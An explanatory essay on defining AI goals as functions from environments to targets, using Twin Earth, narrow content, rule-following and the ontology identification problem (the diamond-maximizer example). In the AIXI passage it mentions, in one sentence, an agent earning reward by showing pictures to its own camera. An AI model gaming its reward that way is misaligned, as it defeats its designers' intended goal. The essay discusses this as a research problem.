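# Whether goals defined as functions from environments to targets apply to worlds their designers never imagined

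## Goals as functions from environments to targets

People usually state a goal by describing an outcome, such as a full tank, a cured patient, or a heap of diamonds. They can also define a goal by a rule, called a goal mapping, that takes an environment and returns a target. The environment is the surroundings and history in which an agent acquired and used its concepts, and the target is what the goal is about in that environment. The advantage is that whoever sets the goal doesn't need to know the target. For example, a brewer who ordered a tank of water in 1750 could not have written "H2O" on the order, because nobody yet knew what water was made of. On a widely held view, the order was still about H2O, and a suitable rule could have identified H2O as the target from the facts about eighteenth-century lakes and rain.

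The idea comes from the philosophy of mind, where one side proposed it in a dispute over what fixes the content of a thought. It is useful in AI research because designers may have to state an agent's goal before anybody knows what the agent will learn about the world, and describing that world may require concepts the designers lacked. A function returns targets only for the environments it covers. The question here is whether it covers a world that its designers could not describe.

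### Twin Earth

Most of this literature draws on a thought experiment from the philosopher Hilary Putnam's *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975). Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is almost exactly like Earth. Its people speak English and may even be exact copies of people here. But the liquid in its lakes and rain, which the locals call "water", has a different, long chemical formula that Putnam shortened to XYZ. At ordinary temperatures and pressures, nobody could tell it from water. A crew arriving from Earth would at first assume that "water" means the same thing there as at home. After analyzing the liquid, they would report that on Twin Earth "water" means XYZ.

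Putnam then moved the story back to 1750, before either planet had the chemistry to tell the liquids apart. Oscar lives on Earth and has a duplicate on Twin Earth with the same feelings, beliefs and interior monologue. Putnam held that Oscar's word "water" already applied to H2O and his duplicate's to XYZ, although their scientists would need about fifty more years to find this out. Since nothing inside the two speakers differs, the difference in what their words apply to must come from outside them.

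Putnam argues that "water" applied to H2O before anyone had heard of H2O because the word can be defined by pointing. A speaker points at a glass and says that this liquid is called water. From then on, something counts as water if it is the same liquid as most of what speakers in that community call "water". Putnam treats "same liquid" as a theoretical relation, so establishing it may take any amount of investigation, and later work can overturn the result. The definition also presupposes that the glass holds water. If it held gin, the speaker would not want the definition to stand, and some "fallback" condition would take over.

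The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* describes two such variations. If some of the stuff that people on Earth call "water" had turned out to be H2O and the rest XYZ, the word would have covered both. If a huge number of different microstructures had turned out to lie behind the same appearance, water would not have been a natural kind (a kind whose members share an underlying nature), and anything with the right observable properties would probably have counted as water.

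The water story has a known flaw: human bodies are mostly water, so Oscar's double cannot be an exact copy. Putnam's other examples avoid this problem. In one, pots that look like aluminum are made of molybdenum on Twin Earth, where the names of the two metals are also switched. In another, the names "elm" and "beech" are switched. Putnam admitted that he could not tell the trees apart, but he would still mean elm by "elm", while his duplicate would mean beech. The difference in meaning comes from other speakers, the experts on whom everyone else relies. Tyler Burge made a similar point in 1979 with a patient who believes that arthritis has spread to the thigh. The belief is false where "arthritis" names a disease of the joints, but the same patient, unchanged inside, could have a true belief in a community that used the word for rheumatoid ailments generally. An environment therefore has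 to include the linguistic community as well as the chemistry.

The content of a thought is the way it represents the world as being, and these cases give two notions of it. Wide (or "broad") content depends partly on the thinker's environment. Oscar's thought that water is wet has a wide content about H2O, and his duplicate's matching thought has one about XYZ. Narrow content depends only on the thinker's internal properties, so exact duplicates always share it. Burge and Robert Stalnaker doubt that narrow content is useful, and Gabriel Segal denies that the examples establish wide content. Supporters of the proposal that follows want to keep both notions.

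### From contents to goals

If Oscar and the duplicate share something that yields thoughts about H2O in one place and about XYZ in the other, perhaps it can be defined by what it yields in each place. Stephen White in 1982 and Jerry Fodor in 1987 proposed that narrow content is a function from environments to wide contents. Block (1986) observes in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology* that the word "I" is the easy case because its meaning takes each speaker's situation to that speaker, so two people who say "I" share a rule but refer to different people. The rule for "water" would look like this, with the third and fourth rows following the variations above.

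| What people call "water" where the agent acquired the concept | What the agent's "water" thoughts are about |
|---|---|
| H2O (Earth) | H2O |
| XYZ (Twin Earth) | XYZ |
| H2O in some places, XYZ in others | either liquid |
| a huge number of different microstructures | anything with the right observable properties |

The left column concerns where the agent acquired the concept, which may not be where the agent is now. If Oscar were moved to Twin Earth, he would go on thinking about H2O and would mistake the local liquid, XYZ, for it. Many philosophers think his thoughts would come to be about XYZ only after long exposure to it. White distinguished the two situations as contexts of acquisition and contexts of occurrence. A single notion of environment can cover both if it includes the agent's history.

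White and Fodor wanted an account of thought, and neither was designing goals. But desires and intentions have contents just as beliefs do, so the step to a goal is short. Take "fill the tank with water". Let *E* be a set of environments and *W* a set of possible outcomes. The goal mapping *g* assigns to each environment *e* a test on outcomes:

*g*(*e*)(*w*) = 1 if, in outcome *w*, the tank is full of whatever "water" is about in *e*, and 0 otherwise.

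A tank of XYZ scores 0 under *g*(Earth) and 1 under *g*(Twin Earth). Two identical robots, one developed on each planet, could have the same mapping and succeed by pumping different liquids. A robot developed on Earth and then shipped to Twin Earth would fail if it pumped from the nearest lake. The environment where a robot is developed determines what its goal is about, and the environment where it acts determines whether it achieves that goal. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Two-Dimensional Semantics* describes the same two roles for sentences, which have a context of use and a circumstance of evaluation. If a goal can be achieved to different degrees, the test returns a number on a scale instead of only 0 or 1, and becomes a utility function.

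Critics doubt that anything about a thinker determines which function is the right one, especially for environments very different from any the thinker has encountered. Supporters of the proposal do not need the function to have a value for every environment. Aydede (1997), in *Pure Informational Semantics and the Narrow/Broad Dichotomy*, writes Fodor's version as a set of ordered pairs, {⟨Earth, H2O⟩, ⟨Twin Earth, XYZ⟩, …}, and calls it a partial function, which means that it has no value for some of the environments under consideration.

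Stich (2011), in *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax*, gives a case where a value seems to be missing. In an imaginary country, people make pots from molybdenum in the north and from aluminum in the south. A northern expert who can tell the metals apart by touch and sight believes, correctly, that pots are typically molybdenum. If an exact duplicate of this expert were placed in the south, the duplicate would handle the ordinary pots there and react to them as to the wrong metal. Stich thinks the duplicate's belief would probably be too anomalous to have any wide content. If so, the mapping for that belief has no value for the southern environment.

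A completion of a partial function is a total function that agrees with it wherever the partial function is defined. A partial function usually has many completions. If a mapping lacks a value in two environments and each has three candidate targets, it has nine completions, and the mapping provides no basis for choosing among them. Commenters on *Implications of automated ontology identification*, a post on the Alignment Forum, discussed this point using the concept of a diamond. They suggested that anyone who assumes a true boundary between diamonds and everything else may already be assuming a completion of people's intuitions. The true function might instead be partial, with no value for a diamond that somebody takes apart molecule by molecule and puts back together.

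### Diamonds and nuclear physics

Every version of Twin Earth so far differs from our world in one respect that an educated reader can follow, and still has liquids, lakes, molecules and speakers. A harder kind of novelty is a change of ontology, the kinds of things, states and properties that a world model uses to describe the world. The standard example in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend, is an agent that should turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* discusses this example at length. The goal looks precise: count the carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms.

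Arbital separates two difficulties, the unknown substrate and the unknown representation. The first is that designers may not know what the world is ultimately made of, and so may not know what a diamond is. A carbon atom has a nucleus with six protons, and protons consist of quarks, but something unknown may underlie quarks. The second is that even if designers understood physics perfectly, they might not know how the agent's model represents diamonds or where in the model to look.

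The clearest example of unknown representation is AIXI, a theoretical agent with far more computing power than any environment it faces. AIXI predicts its sensory input by weighing all the computer programs that might be producing it. Its designers can interpret only the output of these programs, which is predicted camera data. One of the programs may contain a perfect model of the world, atom by atom, but there is no general rule for counting the diamonds in the world that an arbitrary program models. Rewarding the agent for pictures of diamonds does not help, because it could earn the reward by holding pictures up to its own camera.

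To illustrate the problem of an unknown substrate, Arbital restricts the agent's hypotheses to universes of classical atoms, as someone who knew atomic but not nuclear physics might. Each atom in the model has a label, which is 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms it bonds with. A utility function can count the 6s whose lists contain exactly four other 6s, and it has a value for every state of every universe the agent can consider.

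Then the agent runs in the actual universe and observes evidence for nuclear and quantum physics. None of its hypotheses include protons, so the simplest one left is a universe of classical atoms containing an enormous computer that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's camera. The agent goes on to maximize diamond in the imagined universe outside the simulation, though it is unclear what that would look like in practice. According to Arbital, it behaves exactly like an agent that does believe in quarks but assigns the same utility to every universe made of them. In the terms above, the diamond count has no value for arrangements of protons, neutrons and electrons, and the agent behaves as if the count had been completed with a constant for all these new cases, although nobody chose that completion.

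Common sense suggests that the agent should conclude that a carbon atom was always a nucleus with six protons, and keep counting. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and treats a general formula for it as an open problem. One difficulty is that rebinding can raise questions that didn't arise under the old goal. For example, carbon-14 bonds like ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, so it is unclear whether a diamond made of it counts. Arbital compares this to asking how much chimpanzees matter once we think of persons as built from brain regions and cognitive abilities that chimpanzees partly share. The problem would also arise without a revolution in physics, because a realistic agent would not model most objects atom by atom, and the most efficient way to represent a diamond would probably change long before the agent's theory of matter did.

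One commenter on the page calls the problem an artifact of the toy example. On this view, nobody should write "carbon atom" into an agent by hand. The agent would have to learn the concept from perception, and the process that taught it the concept under the old physics could teach it again under the new. This is a fair objection to goals written directly in one ontology. It is also nearly an argument for goal mappings, since a process that turns an agent's history into a target is itself a function from environments to targets, or at least from the part of the environment the agent perceives. However, such a process is not guaranteed to produce a target under every possible physics, or to produce the one its designers would have wanted.

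### The environment and its description

A goal mapping takes environments as inputs, and an environment is a part of the world with a history. Philosophers often model an environment as a centered world, which is a possible world with a particular individual and time marked in it. A mathematical function only pairs inputs with outputs, so it can exist even if nobody can state it or work out its values. In 1750, for example, the function for "water" already paired Earth with H2O, although nobody knew water's chemical composition. One difficulty that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists for White and Fodor's proposal is that it includes no algorithm for finding the function that belongs to a given thought.

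An agent, by contrast, cannot feed the world itself into a calculation. It works from a description, in some vocabulary or some internal format. (What should go into the description is already unclear; Stich complained of not knowing what a context is supposed to be.) Write *d*(*e*) for the description of environment *e* in a given vocabulary. The agent needs a second function, *h*, from descriptions to targets, which gives the same answers as the goal mapping:

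*h*(*d*(*e*)) = *g*(*e*) for every environment *e*.

Such an *h* exists only if no two environments with different targets share a description. Twin Earth violates this condition if descriptions are limited to the vocabulary of 1750. "A clear, odorless liquid that falls as rain and fills the lakes" describes both planets, but *g* returns a different target for each. The vocabulary of modern chemistry can distinguish these two planets, but it may not distinguish every pair of environments with different targets. Some environments may also have no adequate description in the vocabulary, which would make *d* a partial function. David Chalmers's scenarios are one attempt to supply inputs without these defects. Each scenario is a maximally specific way the world might be that nobody can rule out a priori.

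Oscar didn't need such a description for his thoughts to be about H2O, because he lived among samples of it. But that wasn't enough to ensure that he would act on those thoughts correctly. If a trader had delivered a barrel of XYZ to Earth in 1750, Oscar would have poured it into the tank and believed the job was done.

Arbital's two difficulties are both gaps of this sort, and closing one does not close the other. Unknown substrate is a gap between the world and the designers' vocabulary, and unknown representation is a gap between that vocabulary and the agent's internal model.

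### Four failures

When a goal mapping gives no usable answer in an unfamiliar world, four different things may have gone wrong.

The function may have no value for some environments. Suppose a chemist of the 1750s sets the goal of clearing a room of phlogiston, the substance that burning things supposedly released. Phlogiston doesn't exist, so the environment can't supply a target in the way that Earth's lakes supplied H2O. The function may still assign a target, though, because concepts can have fallbacks. For example, "water" would still have applied to something if the stuff that looked like water had not been a single liquid. The function has a gap only where no fallback applies either.

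In other cases the function has a value, but no available procedure finds it. Earth in 1750 is a mild example, since chemists developed the necessary procedure within a couple of generations. In severe cases the problem is permanent. Many functions can't be computed by any algorithm, and the definition of a goal mapping doesn't exclude them.

Several targets may fit a new environment equally well. Once the diamond agent's model includes neutrons, "carbon" could mean "any nucleus with six protons" or "a nucleus with six protons and six neutrons", and a goal written in terms of indivisible atoms does not determine which is correct. Arbital suggests that the agent ask its programmers about such cases rather than simply optimize for a mixture of the candidates. It adds that the agent must then locate its programmers in the new ontology, which can raise the same problem again.

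The description of the environment may also be too coarse to show a difference that matters. Before the model included neutrons, it gave carbon-12 and carbon-14 the same label, 6. Even if the designers clearly wanted the agent to treat the two differently, it had no way to do so.

A finer vocabulary fixes coarseness, and more investigation or a better method may find a hidden value. Neither can break a genuine tie or fill a genuine gap, because the facts about the environment don't determine a single value in those cases. Somebody has to make a decision or leave the goal undefined there. These four problems can look much the same to the agent. A search that finds nothing is compatible with a hidden value and with no value at all, and in 1750 nobody could have ruled out that "water" covered a thousand different liquids.

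## Whether past use of a concept settles new cases

A goal mapping for "fill the tank with water" should return a target even for environments nobody has considered. Many mappings treat Earth's lakes and rain the same way but differ elsewhere, so something has to make one of them the agent's goal. The obvious candidate is how the agent, or whoever set its goal, has used the word "water" so far, but people have used any word only finitely many times, and only in environments they have lived in.

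### One kind, two kinds or many

Putnam made the best case that past use is enough to settle new cases. He argued that past use only has to supply samples, and the nature of those samples determines what the word applies to. If the samples share a hidden structure, the word applies to things with that structure. If there are two structures among them, it applies to things with either one. If there are too many for structure to matter, superficial characteristics decide what the word applies to.

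Putnam gave real examples of words whose instances have one underlying structure, two, or none. Tuberculosis has a single underlying cause. "Jade" covers two minerals with the same texture: jadeite, which contains sodium and aluminum, and nephrite, which contains calcium, magnesium and iron. Some diseases turned out to be only a cluster of symptoms, and in 1975 doctors were still arguing about whether multiple sclerosis was one of them. Putnam thought there were almost continuously many cases in between, and he didn't say how many structures there must be before a word applies based on appearance instead of structure.

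The rule works for people who know no chemistry. Suppose that a piece of metal, X, would have passed every test for gold that Archimedes had, but fails modern ones. Putnam held that Archimedes would have been wrong to call it gold, and that saying so doesn't just impose a modern theory on him. If someone had melted X while Archimedes watched, it might have separated into two metals. Archimedes could have seen that X behaved differently from the other metal he called gold, and would have agreed that it wasn't gold after hearing the explanation. Putnam (1970), in *Is Semantics Possible*, had already left it to scientific theory to identify the essential nature of a kind, such as chromosome structure for lemons and donating protons for acids.

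The rule works even when people are wrong about what kind of thing their samples are. Putnam borrowed an example from Rogers Albritton in which scientists discover that pencils are organisms, with nerves and offspring. If all the local pencils were like this, Putnam says, we would conclude that pencils are organisms. A goal of putting a pencil on every desk would then be about organisms, although nobody who set it had imagined this.

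All this assumes that later theories are better descriptions of the same things that earlier theories described. Someone who denies this will see no reason to use modern chemistry, any more than Neanderthal theory, to decide what Archimedes' word applied to. Putnam answers that such a person should stop talking about what words apply to and talk only about what speakers had good grounds to assert. A designer who takes that advice has no use for goal mappings, and I will not take it here.

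### What the rule takes for granted

The rule leaves the chemistry open, but it relies on the term "same liquid." Putnam counted two things as the same liquid if both are liquids and they agree in their important physical properties. "Liquid" is also a natural-kind term, and Putnam chose not to analyze it. Pointing can't replace the term, because a speaker who points at a glass of water also points at a shape and a temperature. Miller's *Kripke's Wittgenstein and Kripke's Causal-Historical Picture of Reference* opens with the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein raising this problem in 1929, when he asked whether calling a chair Jacob names the chair or its shape.

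The important properties are normally structural, meaning what the stuff ultimately consists of and how the parts produce its appearance. Putnam allowed for ingredients other than atoms, including "earth, air, fire, water, or whatever", but the samples must consist of something. If the correct physics assigned its basic states only to the universe as a whole, it would be unclear what microstructure the liquid in one glass had.

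Even in ordinary physics, the number of kinds depends on how finely one sorts. Water is one kind when sorted by chemical formula but at least nine when sorted by isotope, since hydrogen has two stable isotopes and oxygen has three. Earth's pools contained heavy water, which has deuterium in place of ordinary hydrogen, all along. Cohen (2008) gives this as a reason to count heavy water, but not XYZ, as water. Both ways of sorting give the same answer here, because a word that covers all nine kinds covers the same liquid as one that covers H2O.

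Sorting liquids by formula and sorting them by isotope can give different answers about kinds missing from the samples. For example, hospitals make water with oxygen-15, a radioactive isotope that decays within minutes and is practically absent from lakes. This liquid is water if sorted by formula, but if sorted by isotope it is a new liquid, as XYZ would be.

Putnam would settle new cases by people's interests, since what counts as important depends on them. "Water" can mean the pure chemical in one conversation and the stuff in Lake Michigan in another, and whether silicon-based "tigers" on Mars are tigers depends on the context. This helps with goals because whoever sets a goal usually has a purpose. For example, someone who wants water for brewing has good reason to refuse radioactive water. But a purpose settles a new distinction only if the distinction affects something the person already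 cares about.

### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) contains a much more general challenge. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57. Someone asks for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A skeptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, quus, which Sider, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, writes as follows:

*x* ⊕ *y* = *x* + *y* if both *x* and *y* are less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

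If so, the answer that fits your past meaning is 5. Every sum you have ever done agrees with both functions. The skeptic doesn't question your memory and grants you access to every fact about your past behavior and state of mind, but asks which of these facts makes it true that you meant plus.

Appealing to a general method you learned, such as putting two heaps together and counting the result, doesn't answer the skeptic, because your past counting was also finite and "count" can be reinterpreted in the same way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), the argument applies equally to desires and intentions, because these also have conditions under which something fulfills them. Goals have such conditions too, so the argument also applies to them.

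In the terms used for goal mappings, past use is a partial function, and plus and quus are two of its completions. A quus-like goal could return the same target as the ordinary water goal in every environment that consists of atoms, and olive oil in all others. Everything anyone has done with the word "water" fits both goals.

Kripke called the skeptic's hypothesis crazy, and the conclusion that nobody means anything "insane and intolerable". The argument is also too general to show that unfamiliar worlds are a special problem, because if it succeeds, nothing settles what "water" will apply to even on Earth tomorrow. It is useful here as a test for proposals about what fixes a meaning. Whatever fixes a meaning must select the right function over the whole domain, which the encyclopedia calls the extensionality condition. A proposal that meets this condition for larger numbers may still fail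 to meet it for worlds with a new physics.

### What the thinker would say

One reply to the skeptic is that you were disposed to answer 125 all along. Two of Kripke's objections to this reply matter here. First, dispositions are finite too. Some numbers are too long for anyone to take in, and the skeptic can redefine quus so that it differs from plus only for those. Second, people are disposed to make mistakes, as Oscar was disposed to accept a barrel of XYZ as water, so what they would answer isn't always what they should answer.

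Defenders therefore consider what you would answer if you had unlimited time and memory and made no mistakes. Kripke replied that nobody knows what a person with a vastly enlarged brain would say. We could stipulate that this person carries out your original intention, but that assumes your intention already picked out plus. The objection seems too strict for arithmetic. Adding longer numbers only takes more of the same column-by-column steps, and scientists extrapolate in a similar way when they describe ideal gases.

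An unforeseen ontology poses a different problem from a longer version of a familiar input. Designers who know only atomic physics have no disposition to classify carbon-14 until somebody tells them about neutrons. Idealizing these designers would mean teaching them about neutrons, and their verdict could depend on how they were taught. They might accept a crystal of carbon-14 as diamond if they first learned that it bonds like ordinary carbon, but reject it if they first learned that it slowly decays into nitrogen. Their present state of mind doesn't determine which way of teaching them is right. Archimedes was an easier case, because X would have behaved differently from gold in ways that mattered to anyone who worked with gold.

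Fodor later defended a dispositional theory of wide content, on which a mental symbol's meaning depends on what would cause its use, whatever its actual history. Aydede argues that this theory can't give Oscar and the duplicate different contents. Neither can tell H2O from XYZ, so either liquid would prompt both to think "water", and both have thoughts about "H2O or XYZ". Fodor tried to avoid this by counting only causes that a thinker could really encounter, which would exclude XYZ if the nearest sample were more than a lifetime's journey away. Aydede points out that nobody can really encounter a unicorn either, and Fodor's theory needs merely possible unicorns to explain what "unicorn" means. Aydede suggests that the double content may be welcome. A tank of XYZ would then satisfy a brewer's goal on either planet.

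Fodor's theory also doesn't cover situations that the actual laws of nature forbid. This causes no problems in the actual world, however surprising its physics, because everything that happens there obeys those laws. But an agent that is unsure of the laws has to weigh its options under several hypotheses about them. Most of those hypotheses are false, and where they describe situations that the true laws forbid, the theory leaves the goal undefined.

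### Natural properties as a tie-breaker

David Lewis looked for the missing constraint outside the thinker. If every class of things corresponds to a property, then properties "carve reality at the joints—and everywhere else as well", as Lewis put it (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to David Lewis's Metaphysics*), and almost all of them are useless for explaining anything. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), Lewis proposed that a small minority of properties are natural, meaning that sharing them makes things genuinely alike. When two interpretations fit a person's usage equally well, the one that uses more natural properties is the better candidate. This favors plus over quus and green over "grue", which applies to things that are green before a certain date and blue afterwards.

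Kripke had already rejected a similar appeal to simplicity. Simplicity may be evidence about which of two things someone meant, but the skeptic denies that there is any fact about which they meant. Lewis's proposal escapes this objection because, on his view, naturalness is part of what makes an interpretation correct. Brian Weatherson argues in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* that the common summary of this view, "meaning is use plus naturalness", is at best a fallible heuristic and not the theory Lewis held.

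Naturalness has a large advantage over dispositions when the ontology is unforeseen, because nobody needs to know which properties are natural. In 1750, the best candidate for a word's meaning could already have been a kind that chemists had yet to discover. Naturalness might even settle whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. Lewis suggested that a property is more natural the shorter its definition in terms of fundamental properties. "A nucleus with six protons" is shorter than "a nucleus with six protons and six neutrons", so on this measure carbon-14 would count as carbon.

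The same measure works badly for everyday things. A definition of "lake" or "tank" in terms of quarks would be very long, and some contrived alternative might well be shorter. J. Robert G. Williams discusses three repairs in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*. One counts some large-scale properties as natural, another relies on comparisons of naturalness, and the third adopts a "parochial" standard. A parochial standard would lose the advantage just described, because it depends on a local point of view, and nobody's point of view yet includes the new ontology.

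Breaking a tie by naturalness can also give a result the designers would dislike. If they wanted diamonds that last forever, the shorter definition would give them a slowly decaying crystal. Lewis's proposal may determine what a word applies to, but a designer would still have to check whether that is worth pursuing.

### How the head determines the mapping

White and Fodor's proposal says that Oscar and the duplicate share an entire mapping, so something inside them must determine what "water" applies to in every environment, not just on Earth. Stalnaker objected that Fodor had described what the mapping should do without explaining how to specify it, or how the contents of a head could determine it. According to *What's in the head* (2025), a course handout on Stalnaker's argument, Twin Earth makes the task look easier than it is, because we can stipulate that the two people share every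 internal property without knowing what those properties are.

Stalnaker compared the project to defining a "narrow footprint". An ordinary footprint is a mark that a foot made. To remove the cause from the definition, we could count any foot-shaped dent, whatever made it. This works fairly well, but only because most feet have similar shapes, and it still relies on a fact outside the sand, the shape feet normally have. If we had started with the prints of all animals, including those of hooves and paws, we would have ended up with a long list of shapes that was useless for theory. Something similar could happen to "water". We may easily find a common core when every environment contains lakes and liquids, but be left with only a list once we include worlds with neither.

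The mapping's lack of an algorithm adds to the difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the useful mappings to computable functions, and suggests that the procedure for finding the values may matter more than the function itself. Likewise, knowing that some function has the right values doesn't help a designer build an agent that pursues them.

### The diagonal version

We can generate values without first finding a procedure in the head. We place the thought in various environments and use what we know about wide content to work out whether it would be true in each. The result is a diagonal proposition. Stalnaker introduced this idea for other purposes and later proposed it as an interpretation of Brian Loar's account of narrow content.

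Suppose Oscar looks at a beaker and thinks that it contains water. Each row of the table, which is based on an example in the encyclopedia, represents an environment in which Oscar might have this thought. The columns show whether the thought, with the content it has in that environment, is true of each of the three worlds.

| Oscar's environment | World 1: XYZ in the beaker | World 2: H2O in the beaker | World 3: sulfuric acid in the beaker |
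|---|---|---|---|
| 1: XYZ in the lakes, XYZ in the beaker | **true** | false | false |
| 2: H2O in the lakes, H2O in the beaker | false | **true** | false |
| 3: H2O in the lakes, sulfuric acid in the beaker | false | true | **false** |

A full row gives the thought's wide content in one environment. The diagonal, in bold, gives its truth value in each environment's own world. Oscar knows no chemistry and can't tell which row is right. But he knows the thought is true if the beaker holds the same stuff as the lakes, and the diagonal captures this. It also answers the complaint that the original mapping doesn't make a thought true or false until someone supplies an environment.

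The method is of limited use for unfamiliar worlds, because we can fill in a row of the mapping only if we already know what the thought would be about in that environment. We know this for Twin Earth, but for an environment with a new ontology, it is what we wanted to learn from the mapping.

The diagonal also has values only in centered worlds where the individual marked as the center is having the thought. Stalnaker made this criticism too, in a passage quoted in *Some proposals for understanding narrow content* (2004). Chalmers (2002) shows why it is a problem in *The Components of Content*. The thought that someone is thinking should be false in a world without any thinkers, but the diagonal has no value there because nobody has the thought. Similarly, "I am a philosopher" should be true of any philosopher at the center, even one who isn't having that thought. Chalmers instead works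 out what follows from the hypothesis that a scenario is actual, which doesn't require the thought to be present in it.

The same problem can arise for goals. A robot might have the goal that an island be free of machines. This goal is satisfied in a world where nobody ever built a machine, but that world doesn't contain the robot or its goal, so the diagonal has no value for it. The two-step mapping *g*(*e*)(*w*) can still score this outcome, because the goal has to exist only in the environment *e*, not in the outcome *w*.

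### What to hold constant

Even where the diagonal should have a value, we need to know which environments contain the same thought to find it. Ned Block and Stalnaker argued in 1999 that every likely way of deciding which environments do fails.

We might require only that the same symbol occur in each world. Suppose Oscar's belief that water is wet is something like a sentence in his head. The same mental sentence could mean that dogs have fur when it occurs in another creature. The diagonal would then be true in a world with furry dogs and nothing like water, so it would not capture what Oscar believes. Stalnaker had made the same point earlier about sounds. In some possible language, the sounds of "Water is the best drink for quenching thirst" are a question about the next bus to the zoo.

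Requiring the same wide content excludes too much. The duplicate on Twin Earth has no thoughts about H2O, so the diagonal would not be true there, and the purpose of narrow content was to find something true for both the duplicate and the original. Requiring the same narrow content gives the right results, but it is circular because we were using the diagonal to find out what the narrow content is.

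Another option is to hold the thinker's entire internal state constant. *Some proposals for understanding narrow content* raises the objection that only exact duplicates would then share a belief, which makes the notion nearly useless for explaining why different people behave alike. Unforeseen physics makes this worse. If Oscar's brain consists of quarks and electrons, a universe of classical atoms contains no exact duplicate of it, so the mapping has no value for that universe. Learning the new physics would also change the agent's state, so its goal might no longer count as the same one.

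A compromise would keep the beliefs closest to the concept, such as the belief that water falls as rain and fills the lakes, and let some of the internal state vary. This excludes the creature thinking about dogs and includes the duplicate on Twin Earth. But someone has to decide which beliefs to keep, and a change of ontology can affect all of them at once. If the new world model contains no lakes, rain or liquids, an agent must know what those correspond to in the new model before it can tell whether it still has the same belief about water.

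## Describing unfamiliar worlds in neutral terms

The problem of what to hold constant arises only if we must find Oscar's thought, or something like it, inside other worlds. Chalmers (2011), in *The Nature of Epistemic Space*, avoids it by considering only the thought Oscar has on Earth. We suppose that a description of how the world might be is true, then work out what Oscar should conclude about water. Chalmers calls each fully detailed way the world might be a scenario, where "might" covers everything that reasoning alone cannot rule out. Reasoning alone could not have told a brewer in 1750 what the lakes were made of, so there is a scenario in which they hold H2O and another in which they hold XYZ.

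### The procedure

To apply the goal of filling a tank with water to a scenario in which the lakes hold H2O, one first writes the scenario's canonical description, a statement detailed enough to settle every question about the scenario. The description can't use the word "water", because on Putnam's view water is H2O even in a story about a planet with XYZ in its lakes. A description of that planet could therefore say "water is H2O", which would contradict the conclusion Oscar ought to draw from the description.

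Chalmers therefore allows only neutral terms. Roughly, a term is neutral if a fully competent speaker and their duplicate in any Twin Earth story would mean the same thing by it. "Water" fails this test, while "and", "cause", "friend", "philosopher" and "consciousness" plausibly pass. Terms from chemistry and physics may fail, but philosophers can replace them using a standard device called a Ramsey sentence. Instead of writing "hydrogen", we write that there is a kind of atom that combines with other kinds in such-and-such ways. Putnam counted even "liquid" as a natural-kind term, so a strict description would have to replace it with "stuff that flows and takes the shape of its container".

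The description also has to specify which individual is "I" and what time is "now". If the universe contains both Earth and Twin Earth, Oscar can't work out which planet he is on from a complete outside description of the universe alone.

The next step is to suppose that the scenario is actual and work out what follows a priori, or without further evidence from experience. If the drinkable stuff in the lakes around Oscar is H2O and always has been, he should conclude that water is H2O, so a tank of H2O fulfills the goal. In the other scenario, he should conclude that water is XYZ, so a tank of XYZ fulfills it. Chalmers calls this relation verification. A scenario with canonical description *D* verifies a sentence *S* when "if *D*, then *S*" is a priori.

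A scenario can verify a sentence even if no one in the scenario could check it. *The Nature of Epistemic Space (2001 version)* (Chalmers, 2001) gives the example of life in black holes for which we can have no evidence: scenarios with such life still verify "there is life in black holes". Similarly, a scenario can settle that a sealed tank holds water even if no agent in it could find out.

Oscar can judge each scenario without a definition of water. "The dominant clear, drinkable liquid in the oceans and lakes nearby" summarizes his verdicts fairly well, but Chalmers treats it as a first approximation and defers to Oscar's verdict on each scenario. Designers could therefore use the procedure without translating their goal into neutral vocabulary, as long as they describe the environments neutrally.

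### Actual and counterfactual

In this procedure, we consider each scenario as actual, that is, as a hypothesis about our own world. We can also consider a world as counterfactual, by taking our own world as given and asking how things would have been if it had been different. If Putnam and Kripke are right about "water", the two ways give different answers about whether XYZ is water in the XYZ world.

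| World | As actual: what is water? | As counterfactual, given H2O in our lakes: what would water have been? |
|---|---|---|
| H2O in the lakes | H2O | H2O |
| XYZ in the lakes | XYZ | H2O |

Chalmers says that a world *satisfies* a sentence when the sentence is true of that world considered as counterfactual. The XYZ world verifies "water is XYZ" but satisfies "water is H2O". English conditionals reflect this difference. It is reasonable to say "if the lakes contain XYZ, then water is XYZ", but not "if the lakes had contained XYZ, then water would have been XYZ".

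Whether an agent considers a possibility as actual or as counterfactual can change what it should do. Suppose a robot is still on the planet where it was built but doesn't know which planet that is. It assigns a probability of 0.7 to the lakes containing H2O and 0.3 to their containing XYZ, and it can fill the tank from a lake or from a barrel it knows contains H2O. If it considers both possibilities as actual, the liquid in the lake is water either way, so the lake has an expected score of 1 and the barrel 0.7. If it instead assumes that water is H2O and considers the XYZ possibility as counterfactual, the barrel has an expected score of 1 and the lake 0.7.

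The first calculation is the right one for a robot that does not yet know what its goal is about. The two-step mapping *g*(*e*)(*w*) uses both ways of considering a world. We consider the environment *e* as actual to find the target, then consider the outcome *w* as counterfactual to check whether the tank contains that target.

### Centered worlds as inputs

In the first of Chalmers's two ways of constructing scenarios, a scenario is a centered world, which is a world with a marked individual and time that settle what "I" and "now" refer to. The markings are optional, so some scenarios contain no thinkers, and an empty one verifies "nothing exists". Some thoughts need more markings. In an example from David Austin, a person seems to see two symmetrically placed red spots and thinks of one of them, "that spot is red". If only one spot is really red, even a full description of the world and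 the person's place in it may not settle whether the thought is true, so Chalmers would also mark one of the two experiences. A robot that faces two identical tanks and has the goal of filling "that tank" would need a similar marking.

Scenarios should obey a principle called Plenitude: a sentence is epistemically possible (nobody could rule it out a priori) if and only if some scenario verifies it. A goal mapping therefore has an input for every coherent hypothesis about the environment. The principle covers all possible sentences, including those that need words nobody has coined yet. The brewer's mapping has inputs that contain neutrons, although nobody in 1750 could have written those inputs down.

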